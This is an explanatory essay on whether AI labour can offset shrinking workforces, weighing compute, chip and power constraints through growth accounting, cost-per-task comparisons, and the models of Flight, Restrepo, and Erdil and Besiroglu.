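# Whether AI labour can raise output without more workers, given limits on chips, power and data centres

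## What growth without more workers means, and how chips and power become AI labour

A country's output depends on how many people work, how many hours they work and how much they produce in an hour. In most rich countries the working-age population has started to fall or soon will. AI systems have begun to do work that employers used to pay people for, especially software development, so in principle they could make up for the missing workers. But this work requires chips, electricity and space in data centres, the large buildings that house the chips. Demand for the chips still exceeds supply, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing.

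*AI labour* is work AI systems do that a person would otherwise have to do. Enough of it could allow *decoupling*, in which output keeps growing for decades while population, employment and hours worked stay flat or fall.

Ordinary productivity growth and AI labour both raise output per worker, so the usual productivity figures do not separate them. They differ in what happens when workers leave. An accountant with a spreadsheet can close the books of ten firms instead of two, but if she retires, all ten go without accounts because the spreadsheet cannot do the work without her. With AI labour, a firm that lost its accountant could rent more computing and still get its books closed. This assumes the AI can do the whole job, which is a large assumption.

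### How much AI labour would offset a shrinking workforce

Economists split growth into its sources by a method known as growth accounting. In the common textbook version, output Y depends on technology A, capital K (machines, buildings, software) and labour L:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

The exponent 0.6 is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, and it is a typical round figure for a rich country. For small yearly changes the formula turns into a sum:

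growth of Y = growth of A + 0.4 × growth of K + 0.6 × growth of L

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, makes the same three-way split in its *Compendium of Productivity Indicators* (OECD, 2026) and calls A "multifactor productivity".

If the workforce shrinks by 0.5% a year, output growth falls by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 percentage points. Better technology could offset this if A grew 0.3 points faster, as could more investment if K grew 0.75 points faster. AI labour instead adds to L, which becomes H + M, where H is the number of human workers and M is the number of *worker-equivalents*. One worker-equivalent is enough AI work to match one person's eight-hour day, every working day, on tasks that AI can do. In a country with 100 million workers, H drops by 500,000 in the first year, so M has to rise by 500,000 to keep L constant.

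In the second year another 497,500 workers leave, so M has to rise by that much again, on top of the half million worker-equivalents already running. After ten years the country needs about 4.9 million worker-equivalents running at once. Because the yearly addition hardly changes, a stock of AI labour that multiplied every year would soon exceed the requirement once it reached a substantial size, so the hard part is building it up to that size.

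The weak spot in this sum is the plus sign in H + M, which makes a worker-equivalent a perfect stand-in for a worker. If AI can do only part of the jobs that people leave, 500,000 a year is too few, and it may be that no number is enough. (National statisticians would not do the sum this way at all. They count only people in L, so AI labour would turn up in their figures as more capital, for the chips, and as higher multifactor productivity. Anyone who puts M into L has to take the chips out of K, or else count the same machines twice.)

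The example's decline of half a percent a year is faster than the one projected for the OECD as a whole, but slower than in the countries with the steepest declines. In the OECD's *Employment Outlook*, Bassanini, Farchy and colleagues (2025) projected that the population aged 20 to 64 will fall by 8% across the OECD between 2023 and 2060, or a little over 0.2% a year. In a quarter of member countries, the projected fall is more than 30%, or nearly 1% a year, and in Korea it is 46%.

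GDP per head equals output per worker times the share of the population in work. Bassanini and colleagues assumed that output per worker would keep growing at its 2006–19 pace while the employed share fell from 48.1% to 46.2%. GDP per head then grows by 0.6% a year up to 2060, compared with 1.0% before, and ends up 14% lower than if labour input had kept growing at its old rate. The fall in the employed share accounts for only about 0.1 of the lost 0.4 percentage points. The other 0.3 points are lost because the employed share no longer rises as it did in 2006–19.

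That gives AI labour two possible targets. The first is to keep total labour from shrinking. The second, more demanding, is to also replace the growth that the workforce used to provide. If the workforce in the example had been growing by 0.5% a year before it began to shrink by 0.5%, the second target would take about a million worker-equivalents a year, twice the number needed to keep total labour constant.

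Output per head still rises slowly in the OECD's projection, even as the employed share falls. The baseline therefore already includes a weak decoupling of output from employment, through technology and investment alone. AI labour matters if it can raise growth in output per head above 0.6%.

In its editorial to the 2025 *Employment Outlook*, the OECD itself called AI "by no means a substitute or silver bullet" for missing workers. It would rather bring more older people, women and migrants into jobs, and Bassanini and colleagues calculated that two-thirds of a very ambitious programme of this kind would bring growth back up to 0.9% a year. There may be little time for this. The OECD's *From resilience to risk* (2026) reported that the employment rate in the OECD was a record 72.1% in the first quarter of 2026, but that its growth had flattened and structural labour shortages persisted. The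 OECD's judgement of AI, however, dates from 2025, before the explosive growth in demand for AI coding and agents in early 2026 that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes.

### From wafer to finished task

The physical production behind AI labour starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. A chip factory prints circuits onto the wafer layer by layer. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The factory then cuts the wafer into separate processors. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast, stacked memory that sits right beside the processor. A packaging plant joins processors and memory into a single unit, the AI chip.

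The chips go into racks. One widely used Nvidia rack links 72 of them so that they can run one large model together. The racks go into a building with a power supply, a network and cooling. Ostrovsky (2026) explained in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that less than half of the power an AI data centre consumes goes to the chips. Grid connections have been a bottleneck, and some companies have got round it by burning natural gas on site.

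A running rack uses electricity to produce *tokens*, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes this process for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The rack first processes the whole prompt at once, then writes the answer one token at a time. At each writing step, it has to fetch all 500 gigabytes of weights from memory again, which takes the 72-chip rack about 0.9 milliseconds. One fetch can serve hundreds of users, so operators run many requests at the same time.

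Processing the prompt mostly uses the chips' capacity for arithmetic, while writing the answer mostly uses their capacity to move data to and from memory. Operators can overlap the two jobs, so that the total time is the time needed for all the arithmetic or all the data movement, whichever is longer. A rack with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory may therefore produce hardly any more tokens.

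Tokens are not yet work. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a job in many steps with the help of software tools, might read a stack of files, try a fix, run a test, fail and start over. What an employer gets out of it is:

finished tasks = tokens ÷ tokens per attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Somebody may also have to check the result, and that puts human hours back into the process.

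The scarcest input determines how many AI chips can run. Suppose that in one year factories can make processors for 10 million chips and memory for 8 million, but data centres have power for only 6 million. Only 6 million chips can run, so power is the *binding constraint*. Another processor factory would not raise that number without more power.

In practice, engineers can often use more of a plentiful resource to save a scarce one. For example, Kimi K2.6's designers chose a method of handling long texts that roughly quadruples one part of the arithmetic but leaves the rack with far less data to move. A shortage of any one resource still lowers the total, but over a few years it need not cap it as strictly as the example with 6 million chips suggests.

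### How much AI compute exists

Chips differ a lot in speed, so analysts add them up in *H100-equivalents*, named after Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's value by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's seventh-generation TPU is worth about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million.

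H100-equivalents are based on chips' paper specifications and leave out memory speed, which matters a lot for writing tokens. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. Counts in H100-equivalents may therefore understate how fast the supply of AI labour can grow.

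In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By May, the institute's estimate for all chips sold up to the end of 2025 was about 20 million. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million of these were running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if they take six months. The estimates for individual chips are also rough, and most of the ranges span a factor of two.

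Newer totals are harder to pin down. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported from Epoch AI's data that more than 60 very large sites, open or under construction in July 2026, come to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide. Taken literally, that implies a world total of 44 million. But the 12 million includes unfinished sites, so 44 million is probably too high for what was running. The stock tripled in 2025, and if it kept up that pace from 20 million it would have reached about 35 million by mid-2026, again counting chips sold. (The capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a slower pace than in the surge of 2023, as You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found.)

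About 72% of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Korea, which has the steepest projected fall in workers, can use chips abroad over the internet, but it would then be importing its extra labour.

Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts (GW) of power, close to the peak demand of New York State. The chips alone would need about 12 GW, which Epoch multiplied by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and the rest of the building. Elsewhere it puts the ratio at roughly two, which would make the total about 24 GW. Either figure is an upper limit on the power drawn, because it assumes that every chip sold is installed and running at full power.

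Thirty gigawatts for 20 million H100-equivalents is 1.5 kilowatts each. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Its figure was lower probably because more of its chips were new. A gigawatt therefore supports more AI labour with each generation of chips.

### Training, experiments and inference

Only part of the stock does work for the rest of the economy. Developers use some of it to train models and some for research experiments. The rest goes to *inference*, which means running trained models to do what users ask. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and the combination of research and training. In 2024, research and training took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than to the final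 training runs that produce the models people use.

The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) had a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's middle estimates. If they all split their compute the way OpenAI did, about 3 million were serving users, roughly a fifth of the 16 million that were probably running. This is only a rough guide to the compute behind AI labour, because it leaves out companies that run open models on other chips and includes a lot of casual chat that replaces nobody's work. Much of the remaining stock is used to recommend videos and advertisements, generate images or run models in fields such as biology.

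AI labour could grow several-fold without any new chips if owners moved their compute from other uses, though taking it from research would slow improvement in the models. But this room for growth would not last. Epoch AI worked through a case in which the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple what they have each year, while the world total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years. After that, AI labour could grow only as fast as the supply of chips and power, plus any gains from getting more work out of each chip. Would a shortage of chips or power stop AI labour from growing before it is large enough to replace workforce growth?

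## The view that scarce compute will keep human workers cheaper

A shortage of chips or power would raise the price of compute, and at some price it becomes cheaper to employ a person than to use AI. Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, made this case twice in 2026, in essays written as market commentary for the firm's clients.

In February, Citadel Securities (2026) published a reply to CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional financial memo dated June 2028. In the memo, companies replace office staff with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them cut more staff. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the process has "no natural brake" because a coding agent costs little more than the electricity it uses. CitriniResearch called the memo "a scenario, not a prediction", but Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel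 Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that it had gripped Wall Street.

Flight answered that compute prices would limit how many office workers AI replaces. Replacing them on that scale would take orders of magnitude more compute than the world now uses, and the extra demand would raise the price of each further unit. Once compute for a task costs more than a person, firms stop replacing people, which he called "a natural economic boundary".

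In CitriniResearch's scenario, a typical company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million, saving $15 million overall. If the price of compute doubled, the company would spend $70 million on staff and $40 million on AI after the layoffs, or $100 million and $10 million without them. Both total $110 million, so the layoffs would save nothing. Such a price rise could happen in the scenario, because the chipmaker TSMC is still running at over 95% of capacity. When factories cannot make more chips, users bid against each other, and an hour of compute costs what the last successful bidder will pay, which can be far above the cost of electricity.

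In *The Economics of Intelligence*, published in April, Flight (2026) added that harder tasks need disproportionately more compute. He concluded that AI is a "high-marginal-cost technology" that will mostly help workers instead of replacing them. He still hopes AI is powerful enough to keep American output per head growing at about 2% a year, as it has for 125 years, while populations age.

### The price at which the worker becomes cheaper

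Flight's boundary can be written as a condition. AI is the cheaper choice for a task if

compute per attempt × price of compute ÷ success rate < wage cost of the task

The left-hand side is the expected cost of one correct answer, a measure from *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025). If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, it needs two attempts on average, so a success costs twice as much as an attempt. If the agent never succeeds, the cost is infinite, and the task stays with the person whatever compute costs.

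In an invented example, a task takes an employee four hours at $50 an hour, so the wage cost is $200. An AI agent needs 20 hours on an H100 chip per attempt and succeeds half the time. If the firm pays $3 per chip-hour, an attempt costs $60 and a success costs $120 on average, so the firm uses the agent. If the price rises to $6, a success costs $240 and the firm goes back to the employee, who is cheaper at any price above $5 per chip-hour.

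Assuming that attempts are independent favours the agent, because an agent that fails once may fail every time. But the break-even price is still $5 a chip-hour if the firm tries the agent once and hands failures to the employee. At that price the attempt costs $100, and half the time the firm also pays the $200 wage, so the average cost is still $200. The break-even price falls to $3.75 a chip-hour if someone has to spend half an hour, at a cost of $25, checking each attempt.

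The condition is close to a truism, and everyone in this debate can accept it. They disagree about how far compute prices are from the point where human workers become cheaper, which depends mostly on how much compute each attempt uses. If the agent needed one chip-hour instead of 20, the employee would become cheaper only if the price rose 33-fold, to $100 per chip-hour.

The condition also leaves out any harm a failure does beyond the wasted attempt. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, pointed out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. Where an unnoticed mistake is expensive, the firm will prefer the employee even when the AI costs well below the boundary price.

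### Whether compute grows with the square of the task

Flight's April essay argues that the memory and compute needed per task rise "often more than proportionally" as tasks become more complex, and this claim holds up. The essay opens with a stronger claim, that "compute demands scale quadratically with task complexity". A job ten times as complex would then need a hundred times the compute, and if wages for it rose only tenfold, people would keep the long jobs. However, quadratic growth applies to only part of the compute and memory a task needs.

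When a language model reads a text, each token passes through the model's weights, which takes about two operations per weight however long the text is. This part of the work grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The model also compares each token with the tokens before it, a step known as attention. With twice as many tokens, each looking back at twice as many others, attention takes four times the work. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) gives the total for a prompt of T tokens as

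operations = a × T² + b × T

where a and b depend on the model's size. In a wider model, the prompt has to be longer before the squared term overtakes the other.

*Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) worked this out for Llama 3 405B, an older open model with 405 billion weights, at a length of a million tokens. Scaling its figures down gives the other rows:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Operations for the weights | Operations for attention | Attention's share |
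| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 8.1 × 10^15 | 4.1 × 10^14 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 8.1 × 10^16 | 4.1 × 10^16 | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.1 × 10^17 | 4.1 × 10^18 | 84% |

The two parts are equal at about 200,000 tokens. Doubling a 10,000-token prompt multiplies the arithmetic by only 2.1, but doubling a 500,000-token prompt multiplies it by 3.4. Designers can also change the formula, and in some models they have replaced part of the attention with Mamba layers. The arithmetic in these layers grows only in proportion to length, according to *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025).

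Agents have a second cost that grows with the square of a job's length, and this one is billed to the user. At every step, an agent's software sends the model the whole history again. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the final history is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or about 5 million in all. The software company exe.dev plotted the costs of an ordinary coding session that came to $12.93. Re-reading the history made up half the cost by the time the session reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% by the end.

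That figure already includes a discount for prompt caching, in which providers keep the results of processing a text and reuse them when a new prompt begins with the same text. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the price of cached input at roughly a tenth of the normal price. In the 100-step example, the customer would pay for the equivalent of about 600,000 tokens instead of 5 million. Part of the bill still grows with the square of the number of steps, but that part is a tenth as large. Real savings are lower, partly because caching doesn't make the tokens a model writes any cheaper. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 500 agent sessions and found savings of 41% to 80%.

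Caching reduces computation by more than it reduces the customer's bill. With a cache, each token of the history passes through the weights once instead of up to 100 times, and on Llama 3 405B the whole session would take about 45 times less arithmetic. The model still has to compute attention, and the provider has to hold the history in fast memory and read it again for each token the model writes. The amount read per token grows with the length of the history, so some of the session's work still grows with the square of its length.

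Still, a complex task does not always need a long context. An agent can stop at 100,000 tokens, write itself a summary and carry on with an almost empty context. Ten such stretches use about ten times as much compute as one, not a hundred times as much, though the summaries may omit details the agent needs later. On this evidence, compute grows somewhat faster than task length within a stretch and roughly in proportion to it across stretches.

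Flight could have made a stronger argument from reliability. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of ruining the job in each hour of work. It will finish an eight-hour job in 43% of attempts, so it needs 2.3 attempts on average. It will finish a 40-hour job in only 1.5% of attempts, so it needs 68, and each hour of useful work costs about 29 times as much. Total cost therefore grows faster than the square of the job's length. However, this assumes that the agent has to start again after every mistake. If it can test its work each hour and redo only what failed, it needs about 1.1 attempts per hour of work, however long the job is.

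### Agents that cost more than people

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord looked for evidence of rising costs in a chart that METR had published with its tests of GPT-5. The chart shows the length of task each model could complete half the time at a given level of spending, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. Ord divided cost by task length to get an hourly rate. At their cheapest points, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Rates rose sharply near the limit of the models' abilities. GPT-5 went from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350.

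So some models had reached the boundary at the limit of what they could do. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical use to fall further behind the headline results. He also warned that METR's price estimates for OpenAI's models were probably too high, because they were based on an older model's prices. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The chart can also be read less pessimistically, since a firm can use each model for the shorter tasks it does cheaply and leave the rest to its engineers.

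METR (2026) later directly measured the budget above which people are better value than AI agents. It compared the two on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors need very roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% of extra speed. The agents gave more speed for the money only up to a total budget of between $0 and about $3,000, depending on the AI model used.

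A person was cheaper for the next improvement because the agents had run out of good ideas and could hardly find another improvement at any price. The crossing point looks like Flight's boundary, but the price of compute did not cause it. METR noted that a more efficient set-up would make the agents cheaper but would not move the crossing point dramatically, and probably would not raise the best speed they reached. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) added that METR had not tested the newest models of the time, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

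Flight's example is Uber, whose chief technology officer said in April that the company had already used up its AI budget. He worked out that this meant spending at about 3.5 times the planned rate. But the bill also goes up when engineers give agents more work, or longer tasks that would have taken a person more hours. Whether the agents were more expensive than the engineers depends on the cost per hour of work replaced, which can't be inferred from an overspent budget.

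### High prices and the amount of AI labour

Several people closer to the industry or to economic policy also expect physical shortages to determine how fast AI affects the economy. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, guessed in a February 2026 post that the gap between supply and demand for compute was growing by a single-digit percentage every day, and called compute the "rate limit" on AI's impact on the economy. PC Gamer reported the post in *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* (2026). He cannot have meant that this rate would last, since even 1% a day would multiply the gap by 38 in a year.

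Marcello Estevão (2026) warned in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, an essay in the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s magazine, that energy bottlenecks "could delay AI diffusion" and keep inflation higher. He is chief economist of the Institute of International Finance, so the essay was not the IMF's official position, but a 2026 IMF workshop also listed energy, grids and data centres among the constraints on AI's near-term impact.

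Flight has to show that scarce compute keeps people in their jobs. Kilpatrick and Estevão expect only that it will slow the spread of AI, which is a weaker claim.

The main reply to Flight is that a high price does not switch any chips off. Electricity costs about 15 cents per chip-hour, using the earlier figure of 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and a rate of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner who finds no customers for a chip at $6 an hour would therefore rather rent it out for $5, or even $1, than leave it idle, so the price settles where buyers use all the available chips. A million H100s provide 8.76 billion chip-hours a year. At the example's 40 chip-hours per success, they finish 219 million tasks, whether a chip-hour costs $3 or $6.

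Which tasks go to AI depends on the price of compute. Suppose a lawyer's four-hour task is worth $800 in wages and takes the agent as much compute as the $200 task. At $6 per chip-hour, that compute costs $240, so the agent is too expensive for the $200 task but still saves $560 on the lawyer's. If the supply of chips then doubles, the price falls until buyers have found uses for the new chips, and AI labour doubles too. Scarcity limits AI labour at any given moment, but the limit rises as fast as the supply of compute.

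This reply needs two qualifications. First, valuable tasks may take more compute for each hour of human work they replace, so the same chips would replace fewer hours. Second, the highest bidders for compute may not be using it to replace workers. According to OpenAI figures relayed by the investor Tunguz, the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on inference rose from $14 in late March 2026 to more than $600 by mid-August, and the top tenth spent over $7,000 a day. If AI developers are willing to pay that much to speed up their own research, they may outbid an insurer that wants its claims processed. AI labour in the wider economy could then grow more slowly than the stock of chips.

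Flight's argument is therefore strong against CitriniResearch, whose scenario requires AI to replace a large part of the office workforce within about two years. It is much weaker against a gradual decoupling. The country of 100 million workers described earlier needs only about half a million more worker-equivalents each year, and it can assign them to the tasks where they save the most.

Flight compares the cost of compute with the wage of an available worker. If a shrinking workforce leaves too few people to hire, employers bid up wages, and the boundary rises with them. In the example, a 20% rise in wages lifts it from $5 to $6 per chip-hour, so the agent can compete with workers at higher compute prices where workers are scarcest.

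## The view that compute can grow fast enough to take over from the workforce

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and has been growing much faster than any workforce ever has. No country can raise its workforce by even a tenth in a year without huge immigration, because most people who start work in a given year were born about twenty years earlier.

Economists say that labour is not *accumulable*, meaning that a country can turn part of its output into more machines, power stations and chips, but not into more adults. If AI can do workers' jobs, investment in chips adds to M, the number of worker-equivalents, and total labour H + M can grow while H shrinks. Suppose the country of 100 million workers has chips for one million worker-equivalents and triples them every year. After three years it has chips for 27 million and has lost only 1.5 million human workers.

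That sum takes for granted both that AI can do the jobs people leave and that the tripling goes on.

### Why output would follow compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what happens in the long run under two assumptions. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with compute, including physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines. The second is that compute is finite at any moment but grows without bound. Restrepo has sat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, since May 2025, and discloses this in the paper.

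For each task, people and compute add up:

work done = people + compute ÷ α

α is the amount of compute needed to match one person at a given task. With AGI, α is finite for every task, though it may be so high that using compute isn't worthwhile.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. A task is a *bottleneck* if holding the amount of it fixed either limits how far output can grow or makes the value of an extra unit rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, logistics and science. A task is *supplementary* if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed and its value stays bounded. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

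AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. Suppose it did half of the bottleneck tasks and people did the other half. As compute grew, AI's half would expand but the human half would not, so an extra hour of work on the human tasks would become increasingly valuable. At some point it would be worth using even a very large amount of compute, α, to have AI do them.

From then on, output is linear in compute and labour. A person doing a task with an α of 4 frees four units of compute for use elsewhere, so one more worker adds exactly as much output as four more units of compute. The economy in effect has a single pool of resources:

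output = A × (compute + compute-equivalent of all workers)

A is the output from one unit of compute, and each worker is weighted by the α of the task they can do that requires the most compute. The formula also assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output. Supplementary work that people keep for themselves adds a term that does not grow with compute.

Since the number of workers is roughly fixed, their share of the pool shrinks, and the growth rate of output approaches that of compute. Wages settle at A × α, the value of the compute that could do the same work. Employers would not pay more, because they could buy the compute instead, and competition stops them from paying less.

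For example, a hypothetical economy has 100 workers and two bottleneck tasks, planning and repair. Its output is the square root of the product of planning and repair. Replacing a planner takes one unit of compute, and replacing a repairer takes four.

| Compute (units) | Who does the work | Output | Wage per worker | Workers' share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | People do both | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
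| 100 | AI plans, people repair | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | AI plans, people repair | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 800 | AI plans, people and AI repair | 300 | 1 | 33% |
| 1,600 | AI plans, people and AI repair | 500 | 1 | 20% |
| 6,400 | AI plans, people and AI repair | 1,700 | 1 | 6% |

Quadrupling compute from 100 to 400 units only doubles output, because people still do all the repairs. Above 400 units, it becomes worthwhile to use AI for repairs too, and every four extra units of compute add one unit of output. Quadrupling compute from 1,600 to 6,400 units therefore multiplies output by 3.4. If half the workers then left, output would fall by 3%, from 1,700 to 1,650, whereas without AI it would have fallen by half.

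The wage in the last three rows equals the cost of four units of compute at 0.25 each. This is the boundary at which Flight expects firms to stop replacing people. In Restrepo's model, wages settle at this boundary and output keeps growing because each new chip adds to the total work done.

Restrepo also describes a transition in which compute is scarce throughout, which spreads automation out over time but doesn't stop it. Within each occupation, AI takes over the tasks with the lowest α first. Compute starts out expensive and becomes cheaper as the stock grows. Total wages rise, although some groups of workers see their pay fall for a while.

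If AI can do research as well, output grows faster than compute, at a rate of

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a β of 3, compute growth of 10% a year would give output growth of about 13%. Restrepo writes that this could sustain exponential growth "despite a shrinking population", which is decoupling in its strongest form.

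The model cannot show that compute will in fact become abundant, because that is its second premise. Restrepo supports the premise with the history of computing and with an estimate that the world's capacity could one day rise from 10^21 to 10^54 operations per second, which says little about the next five years. He also notes that his result on wages, that workers as a group end up no worse off, assumes compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If people and data centres compete for a limited supply of land or energy, the proof fails. (Critics attack other parts of the model: *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people's capacity to check AI's work will limit growth, and *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) that physical tasks may need so much compute that people keep them for decades longer.)

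### Energy, land and capital

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether AI able to do most human work could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. It also considers whether limits on inputs such as chips, power and data centres would prevent this.

In their simplest model there is no technological progress at all, and a country invests part of its output in AI workers and ordinary capital. Growth passes 30% if the cost of one AI worker is below

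$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the country saves. They took 10^15 operations per second as the computing power of a human brain, which at 2023 prices came to about $15,000 per AI worker. The country then needs to save 20% of its output, which is normal for a rich country. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. At 10^16 operations per second an AI worker costs $150,000 and the country would have to save everything it produces, so Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive growth unlikely in that case at those prices.

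Their $15,000 estimate could be too low or too high. It assumes that an H100 performs 4 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second, twice the figure that Epoch AI used a year later. With Epoch's figure, the cost doubles and the required saving rate rises to 32%. But the estimate also covers the computing equivalent of a brain running all year round, while an employee works less than a quarter of those hours, so matching one employee's hours could cost less.

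Erdil and Besiroglu then considered inputs that investment cannot easily multiply. In their main model, which includes research, growth keeps accelerating as long as doubling everything that investment can add (machines, buildings, AI workers) raises output by at least 60%. A shortage of land or energy could push the gain below that. But they noted that the sun delivers about 1,000 times as much energy to the Earth as people use, and that buildings and roads cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They concluded that output could grow roughly 100-fold before this happened, even if each unit of output still used as much land and energy as now. At 30% a year, the economy would grow 100-fold in less than 18 years.

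Those figures measure how much energy and land there is, but a data centre waiting for a grid connection is limited by how fast people can build power stations and lines. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss speed under the heading of capital. To grow by 30% a year, the economy needs to expand its machines and buildings at about that rate. China's economy grew by around 10% a year for long periods and 15% in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu think doubling that record is plausible if AI helps with the building, but no country has done it.

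They estimate a 40% chance, based on the history of growth, that a new bottleneck appears before growth becomes ten times faster, but settle on a much lower figure after looking at energy, land and capital. They accept that the acceleration might be short and might end before growth reaches 30%. They also admit that their cost per AI worker ignores the effect of demand on the price of compute, which is the effect Flight's argument relies on. They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI that can do nearly all work arrives.

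Explosive growth is much harder to achieve than decoupling, however. Even if land, energy or slow construction kept growth well below 30%, an economy could still easily make up the 0.3 percentage points that the example country loses each year.

### What forecasts of training runs show

Forecasters have studied in detail whether chips and power can keep up with AI until 2030, but nearly all of this work concerns the compute needed to train one model.

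In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing four-fold a year. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as large as the one for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It estimated how large a run each of four possible limits would allow:

| Possible limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
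| Power, spread over many US sites | 2 to 45 GW for one run | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in passing data between and within chips | — | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch expected power to run short first and chips second. It also thought a company willing to pay for new gas or solar plants could get much more power within three to five years.

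The power estimate has been too low so far. Epoch's central case had American AI data centres growing by 47% a year, from about 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030, which implies about 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. But by then the world's AI chips needed 24 to 30 GW at full power, and the United States has about 72% of the compute added since 2022. Even if 40% of the chips were not yet installed, the American total would have been at least 10 GW.

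Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, extended the trends again. It projected that training runs would reach 10^29 operations by 2030, about 1,000 times as many as the leading models used at the time, and that the largest would need around 10 GW of power. It found no technical obstacle that would clearly stop this growth before 2030. The main uncertainty it identified was whether investors would keep paying for it.

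The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 governments and international organisations, reached a similar view. It states that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without running into hard limits in energy, chips or data. Its figures for the trend are not quite consistent, because 125-fold growth would take only three years at the recent rate of five-fold a year, and the same chapter elsewhere gives about 3,000-fold as the result of continuing the trend to 2030. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs in 2030 to need 4 to 16 GW and think American power projects can probably support about 10 GW. They also note a lack of evidence on whether energy, chip production and investment can keep pace with AI's demands, and report that some experts expect all three to become harder to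 obtain after 2030.

None of this shows that there will be enough compute for billions of hours of work. A training run of 10^29 operations over 100 days would need about 14 million H100s working at 40% of their peak eight-bit speed, fewer than the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. No single company could have used all of those, but Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that one company may own 10% to 40% of the world's AI chips. A company with a 40% share would have enough for the run if the world total were 36 million. The training forecast could therefore come true even if the world's stock of chips hardly grew from its level in mid-2026.

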